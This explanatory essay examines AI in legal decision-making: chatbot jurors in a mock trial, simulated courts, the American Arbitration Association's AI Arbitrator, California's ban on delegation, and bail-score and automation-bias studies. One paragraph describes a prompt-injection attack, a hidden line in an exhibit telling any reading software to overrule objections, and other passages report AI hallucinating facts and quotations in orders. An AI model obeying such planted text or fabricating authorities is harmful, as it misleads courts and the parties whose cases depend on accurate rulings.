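On 24 October 2025 the law school of the University of North Carolina staged a robbery trial with three chatbots as the jury. According to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), students played the lawyers, the victim and the defendant without a script. A librarian's system transcribed their speech and fed it to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the trial went on. Joseph Kennedy, the professor who designed the event, presided as judge. He took the facts from a juvenile case he had once defended.

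The defendant, a Black 17-year-old, had stood near a white student while somebody else demanded money. The legal question was whether standing there made him an accomplice. ChatGPT's first answer leaned towards conviction, Claude's leaned towards acquittal, and Grok's was undecided. After several rounds of deliberation, all three voted not guilty. The real judge had convicted him, and the appeal court had upheld the conviction.

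One invented retelling of one case can't show whether the models were correcting a biased human or missing something the human saw. A student writer in UNC School of Law's *From Brainstorming to Juror?* (2025) noticed that the chatbots recalled the facts in impressive detail but got stuck on whether the defendant was merely present or an accomplice, and seemed to ignore whether he knew the other people involved. Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel afterwards, pointed out that the models gave confidence scores of about 0.55 while describing themselves as undecided, although someone who is 55% sure of guilt in a criminal trial should acquit without hesitation. The preliminary facts behind an objection, such as whether the neighbour was still excited when he shouted, need only be more likely than not, so a score of 0.55 would be enough there if it is a real probability.

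The trial did not test AI rulings on objections, because a human professor had that job. The law school's account mentions no objections, although a defence lawyer might well have objected that the prosecutor called for speculation by asking the victim whether he would have handed over his money if the defendant had not been there. The trial does suggest that the supporting technology for machine rulings exists, since software transcribed unscripted testimony quickly enough for models to follow it. Machine jurors may also have an advantage, because an operator could delete a struck answer from a chatbot's transcript, while a judge can only tell human jurors to disregard it.

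*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* goes further and uses language models for every participant, including the judge. The paper tests its system, SimCourt, on 20 real criminal cases. Three legally qualified experts compared each simulated record with the transcript of the real trial on 30 points, with the two shown in random order. Overall, they preferred the machine judge in 19 of the 20 cases, and the machine prosecutor and defence lawyer in all 20.

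Those figures are striking, though comparing transcripts favours whoever speaks in finished paragraphs. The most relevant of the 30 points for objections was how well the judge kept the examination of evidence lawful, which is the nearest a Chinese criminal trial comes to policing questions. This was the machine judge's weakest result: the experts preferred it in only 11 cases, saw no difference in six and preferred the human in three. The machine prosecutor did worst on lawful questioning, partly because it asked leading questions, the kind of impropriety the machine judge was least reliable at stopping.

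SimCourt scored how properly the prosecutor responded to objections, and the machine did better in 95% of cases. SimCourt did not score whether the judge ruled on the objections correctly.

*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Chinese civil cases, in which the defendant can object while the plaintiff presents evidence. The researchers graded only the final judgment, reasoning that earlier mistakes should show up there. American appeals courts apply much the same logic when they ignore harmless errors. That may be sensible for deciding whether to reverse a judgment, but it is a poor way to measure how often a judge rules wrongly, because it misses every mistake that didn't change the result.

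Another weakness of the grading is that Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model that scored the judgments, had also played the judge in the main experiment. Its average score rose only from 5.11 when it wrote a judgment straight from the facts to 5.19 when it went through the stages of a trial, although two other models gained more. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gives a reason for preferring human graders. In its experiment, models took the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, and experienced members of the chamber and judges assessed the answers. GPT-4.1 extracted dates, parties and procedural steps with more than 97% accuracy, but the models' average accuracy on substance was below 40%. Those models are old now, but a test of objections would still need to measure how accurately a model reads a file separately from how well it reasons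 about it.

One result from Chen and colleagues does apply to objections. Their AI judge works from summaries of the earlier stages because the full record is long, and when they used a weaker model to write the summaries, the quality of the judgments fell from 5.47 to about 5. A ruling under Rule 403 often depends on what the jury has already heard. If the summary left out the surgeon's testimony, the software would overestimate how much the photograph adds.

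### Live witnesses, the clock and a determined opponent

All of these experiments gave the models clean text. The SimCourt team had people proofread the transcripts of the real trials. Nobody has time to do that during a trial, and a system that mistakes "didn't" for "did" will rule on the wrong answer even if it applies the law correctly. Text also leaves out much of what a judge in the courtroom uses. Whether the neighbour's shout was an excited utterance may depend on how the witness imitates it. In the North Carolina trial, the victim described a "menacing" stare, but the chatbots had only that word to go on.

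The experiments also don't test how time pressure affects rulings. The hearsay scores of December 2025 came from models under no deadline. Asking them to reason step by step first raised the average from 73.2 to 76.4, but reasoning takes time, and an objection needs a ruling before the witness answers. Kim and colleagues' models answered at once and scored only a little above chance on yes-or-no questions, though model size and loaded wording confound the comparison. Nobody has measured how a strong model's accuracy on objections changes with the time it is given. The human results have the same gap, because Posner and Saran's judges were not ruling from the bench in front of a jury.

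The last thing missing from these experiments is an opponent who wants the software to go wrong. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) comes closest to supplying one. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge has to be open to persuasion, or there would be no point in hearing the parties, but should not decide for whichever side has the better advocate. They tested this on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had split, so that either answer was defensible. Models of varying ability wrote the arguments for each side, and other models acted as judge. A judge model is too easily led if its decision changes with the advocate's skill while the facts and law stay the same. Earlier research they review found that larger models and models that reason are harder to persuade, which is mildly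 encouraging.

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors of different backgrounds in 500 invented American criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. The statement left the verdict unchanged between 68% and 86% of the time, depending on the model, and made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average. But the simulated jurors were in general more lenient towards defendants from backgrounds like their own. This leniency is hard to reconcile with the blog post's suggestion that formalism is deeply embedded in the model. GPT-4o resisted instructions to feel sympathy, but other models' verdicts changed with the fictional biography they were given, and in *Silicon Formalism* itself some models followed the law no more faithfully than the judges did.

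None of these advocates cheated. They made arguments, good or bad, for the judge model to weigh. A dishonest party could instead plant a line in an exhibit, perhaps in tiny print, that instructs any software reading it to overrule objections to the document. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A human judge who noticed the line would be furious, but a model might follow it. Software that ruled on admissibility would be exposed to this because it would have to read every disputed exhibit, including any written to mislead it.

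### Two hundred rulings in one trial

Nobody has measured the error rate, so this example uses assumed numbers. If software gets 2% of rulings wrong, it will make four errors on average in a long trial with 200 rulings on objections. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 200 right is 0.98^200, or a little under 2%, so there is about a 98% chance of at least one wrong ruling. Even software that erred only once in 300 rulings would have about an even chance of making a mistake during the trial.

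Most of those mistakes would do no harm, and human judges make mistakes too. A two per cent error rate might well be lower than theirs, but nobody can say without a figure for judges. The calculation mainly shows that a court can't plan on error-free trials and needs a way to catch a bad ruling while the witness is still there.

The assumption that errors are independent is weak. Kim and colleagues tested it and found that errors cluster in particular scenarios. If the errors of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had been independent, it would have correctly answered every yes-or-no question that named the correct option for a given scenario in about 3% of scenarios. It did so in 36%. The model tended either to get a scenario right however the question was worded or to repeatedly get it wrong.

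The software's errors may be concentrated in certain trials. Suppose its only fault is that it treats every remark offered to explain a witness's conduct as hearsay, even when the neighbour's words are offered only to show why the witness phoned the police. Suppose such remarks make up 2% of all valid offers of evidence that draw an objection, and still average four per trial. Many trials will contain none, and the software will make no errors in them. A trial built on a police investigation, in which officers keep explaining why they went where they went, might contain 20, and the software will get every one of them wrong.

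If the same software ruled in 1,000 such trials, it would make about 4,000 wrong rulings, as would 1,000 human judges who each erred 2% of the time. The judges' errors would be scattered because each judge has different blind spots, so a lawyer offering a remark to explain conduct would wrongly lose about one time in 50. With the software, the lawyer would lose every time, because each courtroom would run a copy of the same model, which gives nearly the same answer to nearly the same text. The software's errors would also fall mostly on the same side, in this example on prosecutors and others who rely on investigators' accounts.

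Consistency is one of the main benefits that AI could offer courts. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on sentences for two fictional crimes, and the models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. That consistency benefits defendants whose sentences would otherwise depend on which judge they drew. But when a consistent model is wrong, it makes the same error in every courtroom that uses it, so no conflicting rulings alert an appeal court to the problem. Once somebody finds the error, one update can fix it everywhere.

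Courts could avoid a shared blind spot by using different models, but they would then lose the consistency of using just one. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that asked five models whether someone should break a contract for a better deal if the other side could be fully compensated. When the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. The models were giving advice rather than rulings, and nobody has run the same comparison on objections. If the gap on objections were nearly as wide, whether the neighbour's remark was admitted could depend on which company had won the county's contract.

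## The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

No court is known to use software to rule on objections, but the American Arbitration Association, a private body, has software that drafts the decision in an entire case. In arbitration, a private alternative to a lawsuit, the parties agree by contract to let a neutral person, the arbitrator, decide their dispute. The arbitrator's decision, called the award, is binding, and courts normally enforce it as they would a judgment.

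The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit that runs arbitrations, began offering its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first AI tool that a major arbitration institution had deployed to generate awards. The cases it handles have no live witnesses, so there are no spoken objections that need a ruling within seconds. But the association has had to specify who may correct the software's mistakes and by when, which no court has yet done for AI rulings on objections.

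### From filing to signature

Suppose a subcontractor claims $60,000 for digging an extra drainage trench, and the main contractor replies that nobody approved it. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the subcontractor files the claim and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fee and the human arbitrator's pay. The contractor then has ten business days to accept the process. If it refuses, the association refunds the money, and the dispute goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for that. If it accepts, both sides have consented to let the AI "make a preliminary decision in the case".

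The subcontractor then uploads its argument, exhibits and legal authorities, the contractor answers, and the subcontractor may reply, with ten business days for each filing. The software summarises the material as it arrives, and the parties check the summaries. The software also picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), it then summarises the whole case, and both parties may comment on the summary. The arbitrator reads the comments and settles the structure of the analysis. The software analyses the issues and drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the award before signing it.

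The parties are good at catching some errors. If a summary turned the contractor's letter refusing the trench into an approval, the contractor would almost certainly notice, because it wrote the letter and has $60,000 at stake. But suppose the software rejects the claim because the contract requires written approval for extra work, and overlooks exhibits showing that the contractor had paid for two earlier extras approved only by telephone. Those payments might mean that the contractor had given up the requirement. The error would be in the analysis of the issues and in the draft award. The parties see neither, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, so only the human arbitrator could catch it.

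That person has limited time, because the award is due within five business days of the end of the feedback stage. The money is limited too. If the arbitrator charged $500 an hour and received the entire $2,500, it would pay for five hours, which may be enough for a thin file and is unlikely to be enough for a thick one. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* noted in March 2026 that the association had published no firm guidance on how deeply the human must review the draft. (Whether people really check a machine's advice is something researchers have tested on a judge in Wisconsin.)

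### Training, speed and the missing number

The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards and refined it with help from arbitrators and construction lawyers. Its partner was QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*.

Construction was a sensible place to start, since many of these disputes depend on contracts, invoices and dates. Omer Er, a lawyer quoted in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), worries that past awards carry the biases of the people who wrote them, and that the software may suppress legal arguments absent from those awards. Awards also explain who won and why, but probably include little about which documents the arbitrator refused to consider,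 so even 1,500 of them would provide little useful training for ruling on evidentiary objections.

The service began with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide on documents alone. It now takes commercial disputes of the same kind, according to the association's page, though some lawyers still described it in November 2026 as limited to construction.

By the association's own figures, the system resolves cases 20–25% faster and costs 35–45% less than ordinary documents-only arbitration. The association also told Bloomberg reporters that a case could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). The two claims about time are hard to reconcile, because the midpoints of those ranges imply a saving of about 44%. The rules also allow a slower pace. If everyone used the full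 time allowed, the answer, three submissions and award would take 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the feedback stage.

The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, dated 13 October 2025, already included the 20–25% claim about three weeks before the service opened, so the figure came from testing. By March 2026 the system had not produced an award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). No later count seems to be public, and the association's page, which lists five prizes and a Webby nomination for the product, does not give the number of disputes it has decided.

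Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, partly attributes the slow start to the need for both sides to consent. This is plausible, since a contractor who expects to lose has little reason to agree to a faster process. The consent rule also limits what a court could copy, because defendants in lawsuits and prosecutions have not chosen to be there, unlike companies that agree to this process and its risks.

ADR Chambers (2026), a Toronto arbitration provider, launched a similar service called aiADR for small disputes in August, and it describes the software's role more bluntly. The software makes findings of fact and law and "reaches a decision", and a human arbitrator then confirms that the reasoning is sound.

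Lawyers can already rehearse against this software, much as they could against a judge's tool from a shared supplier. The Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced in March, takes one party's submissions and produces a non-binding decision using the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. The association openly promotes it for developing strategy. The subcontractor could run its case through the simulator, rewrite a weak paragraph and try again before filing. The contractor could do the same, so the arrangement is fair if both parties can pay. But anyone who wants to exploit the software's tendencies can study them by testing a case repeatedly. A lawyer can also learn a human arbitrator's habits, but can't have the arbitrator decide the same case over and over.

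### Protesting against a document

Arbitrators in the United States generally need not follow the rules of evidence. They tend to admit disputed documents and decide later how much weight to give them, as judges do in much of continental Europe. So a party that uses the AI arbitrator instead of going to trial gives up mostly what it would also give up in ordinary arbitration.

The AI Led Arbitration Rules have no procedure for objecting to evidence. A party can object only to the human arbitrator, not to the software, and the association will remove the arbitrator if the objection is on grounds such as bias or lack of diligence. A party that loses trust in the software partway through can leave only if the other side agrees or the association decides that the case does not suit the platform.

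Under the rules, the software and the human arbitrator may consider only the arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. The rules don't address whether a particular document within a submission should count, so that question falls under a catch-all provision, which leaves such situations to the association or the human arbitrator. Formally, a person decides, but the software has already read and summarised the document by the time that person looks at it.

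The subcontractor might upload an email in which the contractor's site manager wrote, "The owner's engineer told me she's fine with the extra trench." At a trial, the contractor's lawyer would object that this is hearsay, and the judge would have to rule on the manager's and the engineer's statements separately. The manager's words are probably admissible against the contractor, because he worked for the contractor and was writing about his job. The engineer works for the owner, so her words would need their own hearsay exception.

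In the AI process, the contractor would write in its next submission that the arbitrator should disregard the engineer's remark, or give it little weight, because nobody has heard from her. No one would sustain or overrule this objection. The award might address it, but the rules require only "brief reasoning", so the contractor might never learn whether the remark decided the case. A judge who says only "overruled" gives no more explanation, but the lawyer learns immediately that the remark has been admitted and can call the engineer to answer it.

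If the subcontractor holds the email back until its reply, which is the last filing unless there is a counterclaim, the contractor would have to object in its comments on the AI's summaries, a stage meant for checking that the summaries are accurate.

A privileged document is a harder case, because the objection is that nobody should have read it. If the subcontractor uploaded a confidential letter from the contractor's lawyer, the contractor could ask the association or the human arbitrator to step in under the catch-all provision. Software has an advantage here, because the association could delete the letter and rerun the analysis without it, whereas a person who had read the letter could not start afresh. The rules do not require the association to do this.

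### If the AI "gets it wrong"

The American Arbitration Association says in its FAQ that the human arbitrator must find and correct any faults "before issuing the final award", and that accountability "stays human".

The arbitrator needs to catch mistakes before signing the award. Afterward, a party has ten business days to ask for the correction of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, and the arbitrator may not reopen anything else. By using the rules, the parties also agree that neither the association nor the arbitrator is liable for any act or omission connected with the case, much as the law protects judges from suit, and that they won't call either to testify about it. So the human arbitrator is accountable in the sense of having to sign the award, but a party who loses because of a mistake the arbitrator missed has no claim against anyone the rules mention. The rules don't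 protect QuantumBlack, though whether a developer can be sued is a separate question.

That leaves the courts, which can vacate an award, meaning cancel it. Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act gives four grounds:

1. a party obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means;
2. an arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt;
3. an arbitrator committed misconduct, for instance by refusing to hear evidence "pertinent and material to the controversy";
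4. the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they made no final and definite award.

An ordinary mistake of law or fact is not on the list, and in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) the Supreme Court held that parties cannot add it by contract. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Arbitrator Award Containing Clear Factual Error* describes a case in which an employee named Gates won unpaid overtime and legal fees from her employer, VIP. The fees included time spent on counterclaims, although the two sides had agreed to bear their own costs for those claims. VIP had not reminded the arbitrator of the agreement, and the federal appeals court for the western states let the award stand. This is harsher than the harmless error rule, because the mistake clearly cost VIP money.

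Under the third ground, an arbitrator who refuses to look at an important document risks having the award overturned, while one who admits the engineer's second-hand remark risks almost nothing. So human arbitrators have learned to admit nearly everything. Software that drafts awards would be safe from challenge on this ground if it did the same. Even if it read an exhibit and missed its significance, as with the two earlier payments, a court would probably call that a mistake rather than a refusal to hear evidence.

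A party might do better with the fourth ground, arguing that an arbitrator who leaves the decision to AI exceeds the powers that the parties gave to a person. John LaPaglia made this argument after losing an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the online game shop Steam, in which he alleged anticompetitive conduct and a defective game. Michael Saydah heard the claim over ten days in December 2024 as an ordinary American Arbitration Association case, before the AI Arbitrator existed.

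LaPaglia (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, asked a federal court in San Diego to cancel the award. According to International Arbitration, a specialist website, he alleged that Saydah had talked of wanting to finish quickly because of an upcoming trip to the Galápagos. The final brief arrived on 23 December, and the 29-page award followed on 7 January. Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* also reports the allegation that Saydah had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article.

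None of this shows that a machine decided the case, since a lawyer can write 29 pages in two weeks. An even weaker argument in the petition, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), was that a law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether AI wrote one paragraph of the award, and ChatGPT found the awkward phrasing and repetition suspicious. Chatbots are unreliable judges of that, and human arbitrators also write awkward, repetitive paragraphs. The serious allegation was that the award relied on facts about the games market that neither side had put in evidence or argued. An arbitrator can do that without AI, but an AI hallucination would look the same.

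On 9 December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether LaPaglia's allegations were true. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself let a federal court hear a case, so a petitioner needs another basis for jurisdiction, such as a federal question in the petition itself or a dispute between citizens of different states over more than $75,000. Bloomberg Government reports that LaPaglia had neither. His underlying competition complaint did not help, because the Supreme Court held in *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022) that a court asked to vacate an award may not look through the petition to the underlying dispute to find jurisdiction.

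The drainage subcontractor would face the same obstacle because its $60,000 claim is also too small. Many disputes that suit the AI Arbitrator will be below the threshold, so state courts would hear most challenges to its awards.

David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg that he doubted a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to vacate an award. But a Quebec court annulled an award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* because the arbitrator had improperly delegated the decision to AI, as Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) recounts. The court was not applying section 10, but its reasoning resembles the argument LaPaglia never got to test.

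### California's ban on delegation

California has since written that argument into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the law, an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. An arbitrator also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, where practical, letting them comment. If the second rule had been in force, and LaPaglia had been right about the games market, he would have had a much clearer complaint.

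ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification* lists several other safeguards that the legislature removed from the bill. One deleted sentence would have required arbitrators to "assume responsibility for all aspects of an award". Another would have barred them from delegating tasks that could influence a decision, which might well have covered summarising the evidence. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for judges to disclose whether anyone relied on generative AI in researching or drafting a ruling. Instead, the law requires the state's Judicial Council to revisit its own standard on judges' use of AI. A California judge who followed an AI tool's suggestion to sustain an objection would therefore not violate this statute.

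Whether the AI Arbitrator breaks the statute is uncertain. The association can argue that its human arbitrator makes the decision because they may rewrite every word. A losing party can reply that the software selects the issues, analyses them and proposes the winner, and that the association's own rules call this a preliminary decision, which sounds like part of a decision-making process. The association can also argue that the statute forbids an *arbitrator* to delegate, whereas here the parties hand the first decision to the software when they accept the rules, before any human arbitrator has been appointed. A court might reject this argument because the human still chooses how far to rely on the draft.

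The Federal Arbitration Act may also limit the ban. It requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements on their terms, and Horton warns that a categorical state ban on AI risks conflicting with that requirement. The California Senate's analysts, who looked at the association's product in January, thought an earlier version of the bill avoided this conflict because it regulated how arbitrators use AI rather than which disputes can go to arbitration. Amy Schmitz of Ohio State University points out, however, that an award that no human has signed off on might not be enforceable under the act.

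The new law does not state what happens to an award made in breach of it. A party would probably have to argue that the arbitrator exceeded their powers, which is also a ground for vacating awards under California's arbitration act. The party would then need evidence of what the human arbitrator did with the draft. The parties never see the draft and have agreed not to call the arbitrator as a witness, and the association decides which case documents are too confidential to release.

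## A randomised trial of algorithmic advice to a judge in Wisconsin

The American Arbitration Association's human arbitrator protects the parties only by noticing what is wrong with the software's draft. Most plans for AI in court, and laws such as the EU's AI Act, depend on a similar check. The best evidence from a real court on whether such checking works comes from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. For two and a half years, judges there saw a computed risk score in a randomly chosen half of cases and decided the other half without it.

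### The score and the randomisation

After an arrest in Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner (the research papers mostly say "judge") sets the terms of the person's release before trial. These can include a signature bond, which requires no money, or cash bail, which requires the person to deposit a set sum first.

The Public Safety Assessment, which the foundation Arnold Ventures paid to develop, is a fixed formula, not a language model. It rates from 1 to 6 the risk that the person will miss a court date if released and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. According to Harvard's Access to Justice Lab, which ran the trial, the formula uses criminal history and age but not race or gender. A second formula combines these ratings with local policies and resources to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The commissioner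 may ignore the recommendation.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and both lawyers received the score only for randomly chosen hearings (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). The two groups of arrested people were therefore alike on average, so any difference in how commissioners treated them that is larger than chance would produce must come from the score.

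### Marking a bail decision right or wrong

The most detailed analysis is *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. A decision counts as right if it matches what the person would have done on a signature bond. A judge can therefore err by demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble or by releasing someone who goes on to commit a new crime.

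Mistaken releases show up in arrest records. Unnecessary cash bail does not, because nobody can observe how a person on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers used the randomisation to get round this. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would stay out of trouble if released. Judges release 550 of those who would stay out of trouble without the score, and 570 with it. If the unknown number is 700, unnecessary cash bail falls from 150 cases to 130. If it is 650, it falls from 100 to 80. Either way there are 20 fewer cases, so the researchers can measure how much the score changes the number of mistakes without knowing how many mistakes there are.

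The analysis counts cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if bail would have made no difference. Griffin and colleagues estimate that the bail decision affects the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. The analysis therefore measures how well judges predict behaviour, which is only part of what makes a bail decision good.

### The judge alone, the judge with the score, the score alone

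In a 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues report that the judge imposed cash bail in 238 of 943 cases (25%) without the score and in 243 of 948 (26%) with it. The judge departed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when it was hidden and in just under 25% when it was shown. So the score moved decisions towards the recommendation, but not very far. Even when shown a recommendation of cash bail, the judge chose a signature bond in 162 of 335 cases, nearly half.

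The judge was far from rubber-stamping the recommendations, but the decisions got no better. The score produced no statistically significant change in the overall rate of mistakes or in either kind of mistake, and the estimates were fairly precise. The researchers also found no clear sign that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to reject.

The formula never decided a case alone, so the researchers could only estimate a range for how well it would have performed. When the judge released someone for whom the formula recommended cash bail, they could see whether that person offended. When the judge imposed cash bail against the formula's recommendation, they could not see what the person would have done if released, so they calculated the best and worst cases. The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of all cases, about ten percentage points more often than the judge imposed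 it, and would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail. Its overall error rate was also clearly higher than the judge's for arrested people who were not white.

The judge alone is clearly better than the formula if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better, and the formula was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. They also gave the formula's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from Meta. Like the formula, it called for cash unnecessarily more often than the judge did. Llama 3 is a weak model by current standards, and it had only those inputs, while the judge had the whole hearing.

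The final report by Griffin and colleagues is consistent with this. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. But 28% of people in the group with the score went on to commit a new crime, against 27% in the other group, a difference well within chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change either. Griffin and colleagues suggest this was probably because the score predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County and bail itself deterred few people. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the score led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky, but little effect overall.

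In the county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the score for every eligible person in custody, although the trial still had two years of follow-up to run.

It is reassuring that the judge rejected many of the formula's harsher recommendations, but the judge imposed about as much cash bail without the formula. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, finds that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The quality of the advice may explain much of this. Commissioners had little reason to defer to a crude score, and a judge might defer much more to a language model that is usually right and gives its reasons in fluent legal English.

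### When people check a language model

Deferring too much in this way is automation bias, and its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, the user follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it. For example, a judge has just heard that the neighbour shouted as the cars collided, but sustains a hearsay objection to the shout because the screen suggests it. In an error of omission, the user misses something because the machine did not mention it. This happens if the screen shows "hearsay" without mentioning excited utterances, and the judge doesn't think of the exception.

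*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which experience only partly protected radiologists from bad advice. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a language model or any real product, but a judge would be in a similar position with a tool that had been right all week.

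*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest legal experiment. The researchers worked with the Los Angeles court on debt cases in which the defendant never responds and the creditor asks to win by default. They audited 188 such judgments that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused them. They then had 66 law students check cases against seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued in time. In half of the reviews, the students were given a language model's recommendations, each linked to highlighted quotations in the case file.

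The students with AI were right about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those without it, and took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but accepted some on questions that unaided students would have got right. The AI alone was right about 93% of the time, and the students' improvement on it of about one percentage point was not statistically significant. The sample included few real defects. On one requirement, whether the creditor had proved who owned the debt, both groups missed half of the six defective filings.

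Doctors have also done well at this. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a model's responses. They usually spotted them, and doctors working with the model made fewer errors overall. By contrast, the psychology review cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed significant automation bias towards a leading language model even when it was wrong.

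*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment with actual judges. It randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with only general training, or no assistant. The experiment did not measure whether judges caught errors. At the median level of exposure, districts whose judges had the assistant and the specific training resolved 6.3% more cases. Appeals fell slightly, but they are no better a measure of wrong rulings in Pakistan than in the United States. The training also steered judges away from open-ended legal questions, where checking the answer takes more effort, and towards tasks such as improving their own text. Whether a remark fits a hearsay exception is closer to the kind of question the training discouraged.

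### A suggested "sustained" on the screen

A judge ruling on an objection would usually have far less time than the Los Angeles students, who could spend ten minutes on a case. In Los Angeles the AI helped most when someone had to search many pages for a fact, because checking a highlighted date takes less time than finding it. Objections are seldom like that. To check a suggested "sustained", the judge has to ask why the lawyer is offering the remark and whether an exception applies, which is nearly all the work of ruling without help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as output gets harder to verify. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, judges said one AI-written text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and a judge with four seconds to rule would not have time to do that.

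It is reasonable to expect judges to accept most suggested rulings, but these experiments did not test that directly. None showed a judge a suggested ruling during live testimony or tested whether deference rises as the time to decide shrinks, and the people who deferred most were not judges. A judge who has ruled on thousands of hearsay objections may have an answer before the suggestion appears, and would then use it as a second opinion. Courtrooms also have a safeguard that radiology lacks, because the lawyer disadvantaged by a bad suggestion is present and can challenge it immediately, for example by citing the excited utterance exception.

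Always following the software might not be bad for accuracy. Suppose a judge alone would get 10 of 200 rulings wrong and the software would get 4 wrong. A judge who always follows the software makes 4 errors, while one who catches two of its errors but wrongly overrides three of its correct suggestions makes 5. These numbers are invented, but the Dane County judge rejected many recommendations without clearly choosing the right ones to reject, which suggests that the second pattern is realistic. If the judge always followed the software, however, the judge's approval would be a formality, while the legal system would still treat the ruling as the judge's own. A court might also want a person there because people see machine adjudication as less fair than human judging, as *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) notes.

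The design could be improved by having the judge press "sustain" or "overrule" before seeing any advice, with the software showing its recommendation only when it differed from the judge's choice. That would preserve the judge's own first view and make each disagreement visible. It would also take a second or two longer, and a judge who had already ruled aloud might be reluctant to reverse the ruling in front of a jury.

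An experiment modelled on Dane County could test much of this in mock trials. Professional judges would rule on scripted objections, with AI suggestions shown for a random half, some of them deliberately wrong. Hearsay rulings would be easier to mark than the decisions in the bail study, because evidence specialists could agree on the correct rulings beforehand and no outcomes would be missing. Specialists would often disagree about unfair prejudice under Rule 403, so there the experiment could show how often a suggestion changed a judge's ruling, but not whether the change was a mistake.

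## A US appeal court removes a judge from a case after an AI-assisted order

The lawyers in Dane County received the same risk score as the commissioner, but nobody told the lawyers in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a federal case in Mississippi, that AI had helped to write an order. They became suspicious because the order was full of people and quotations that did not exist.

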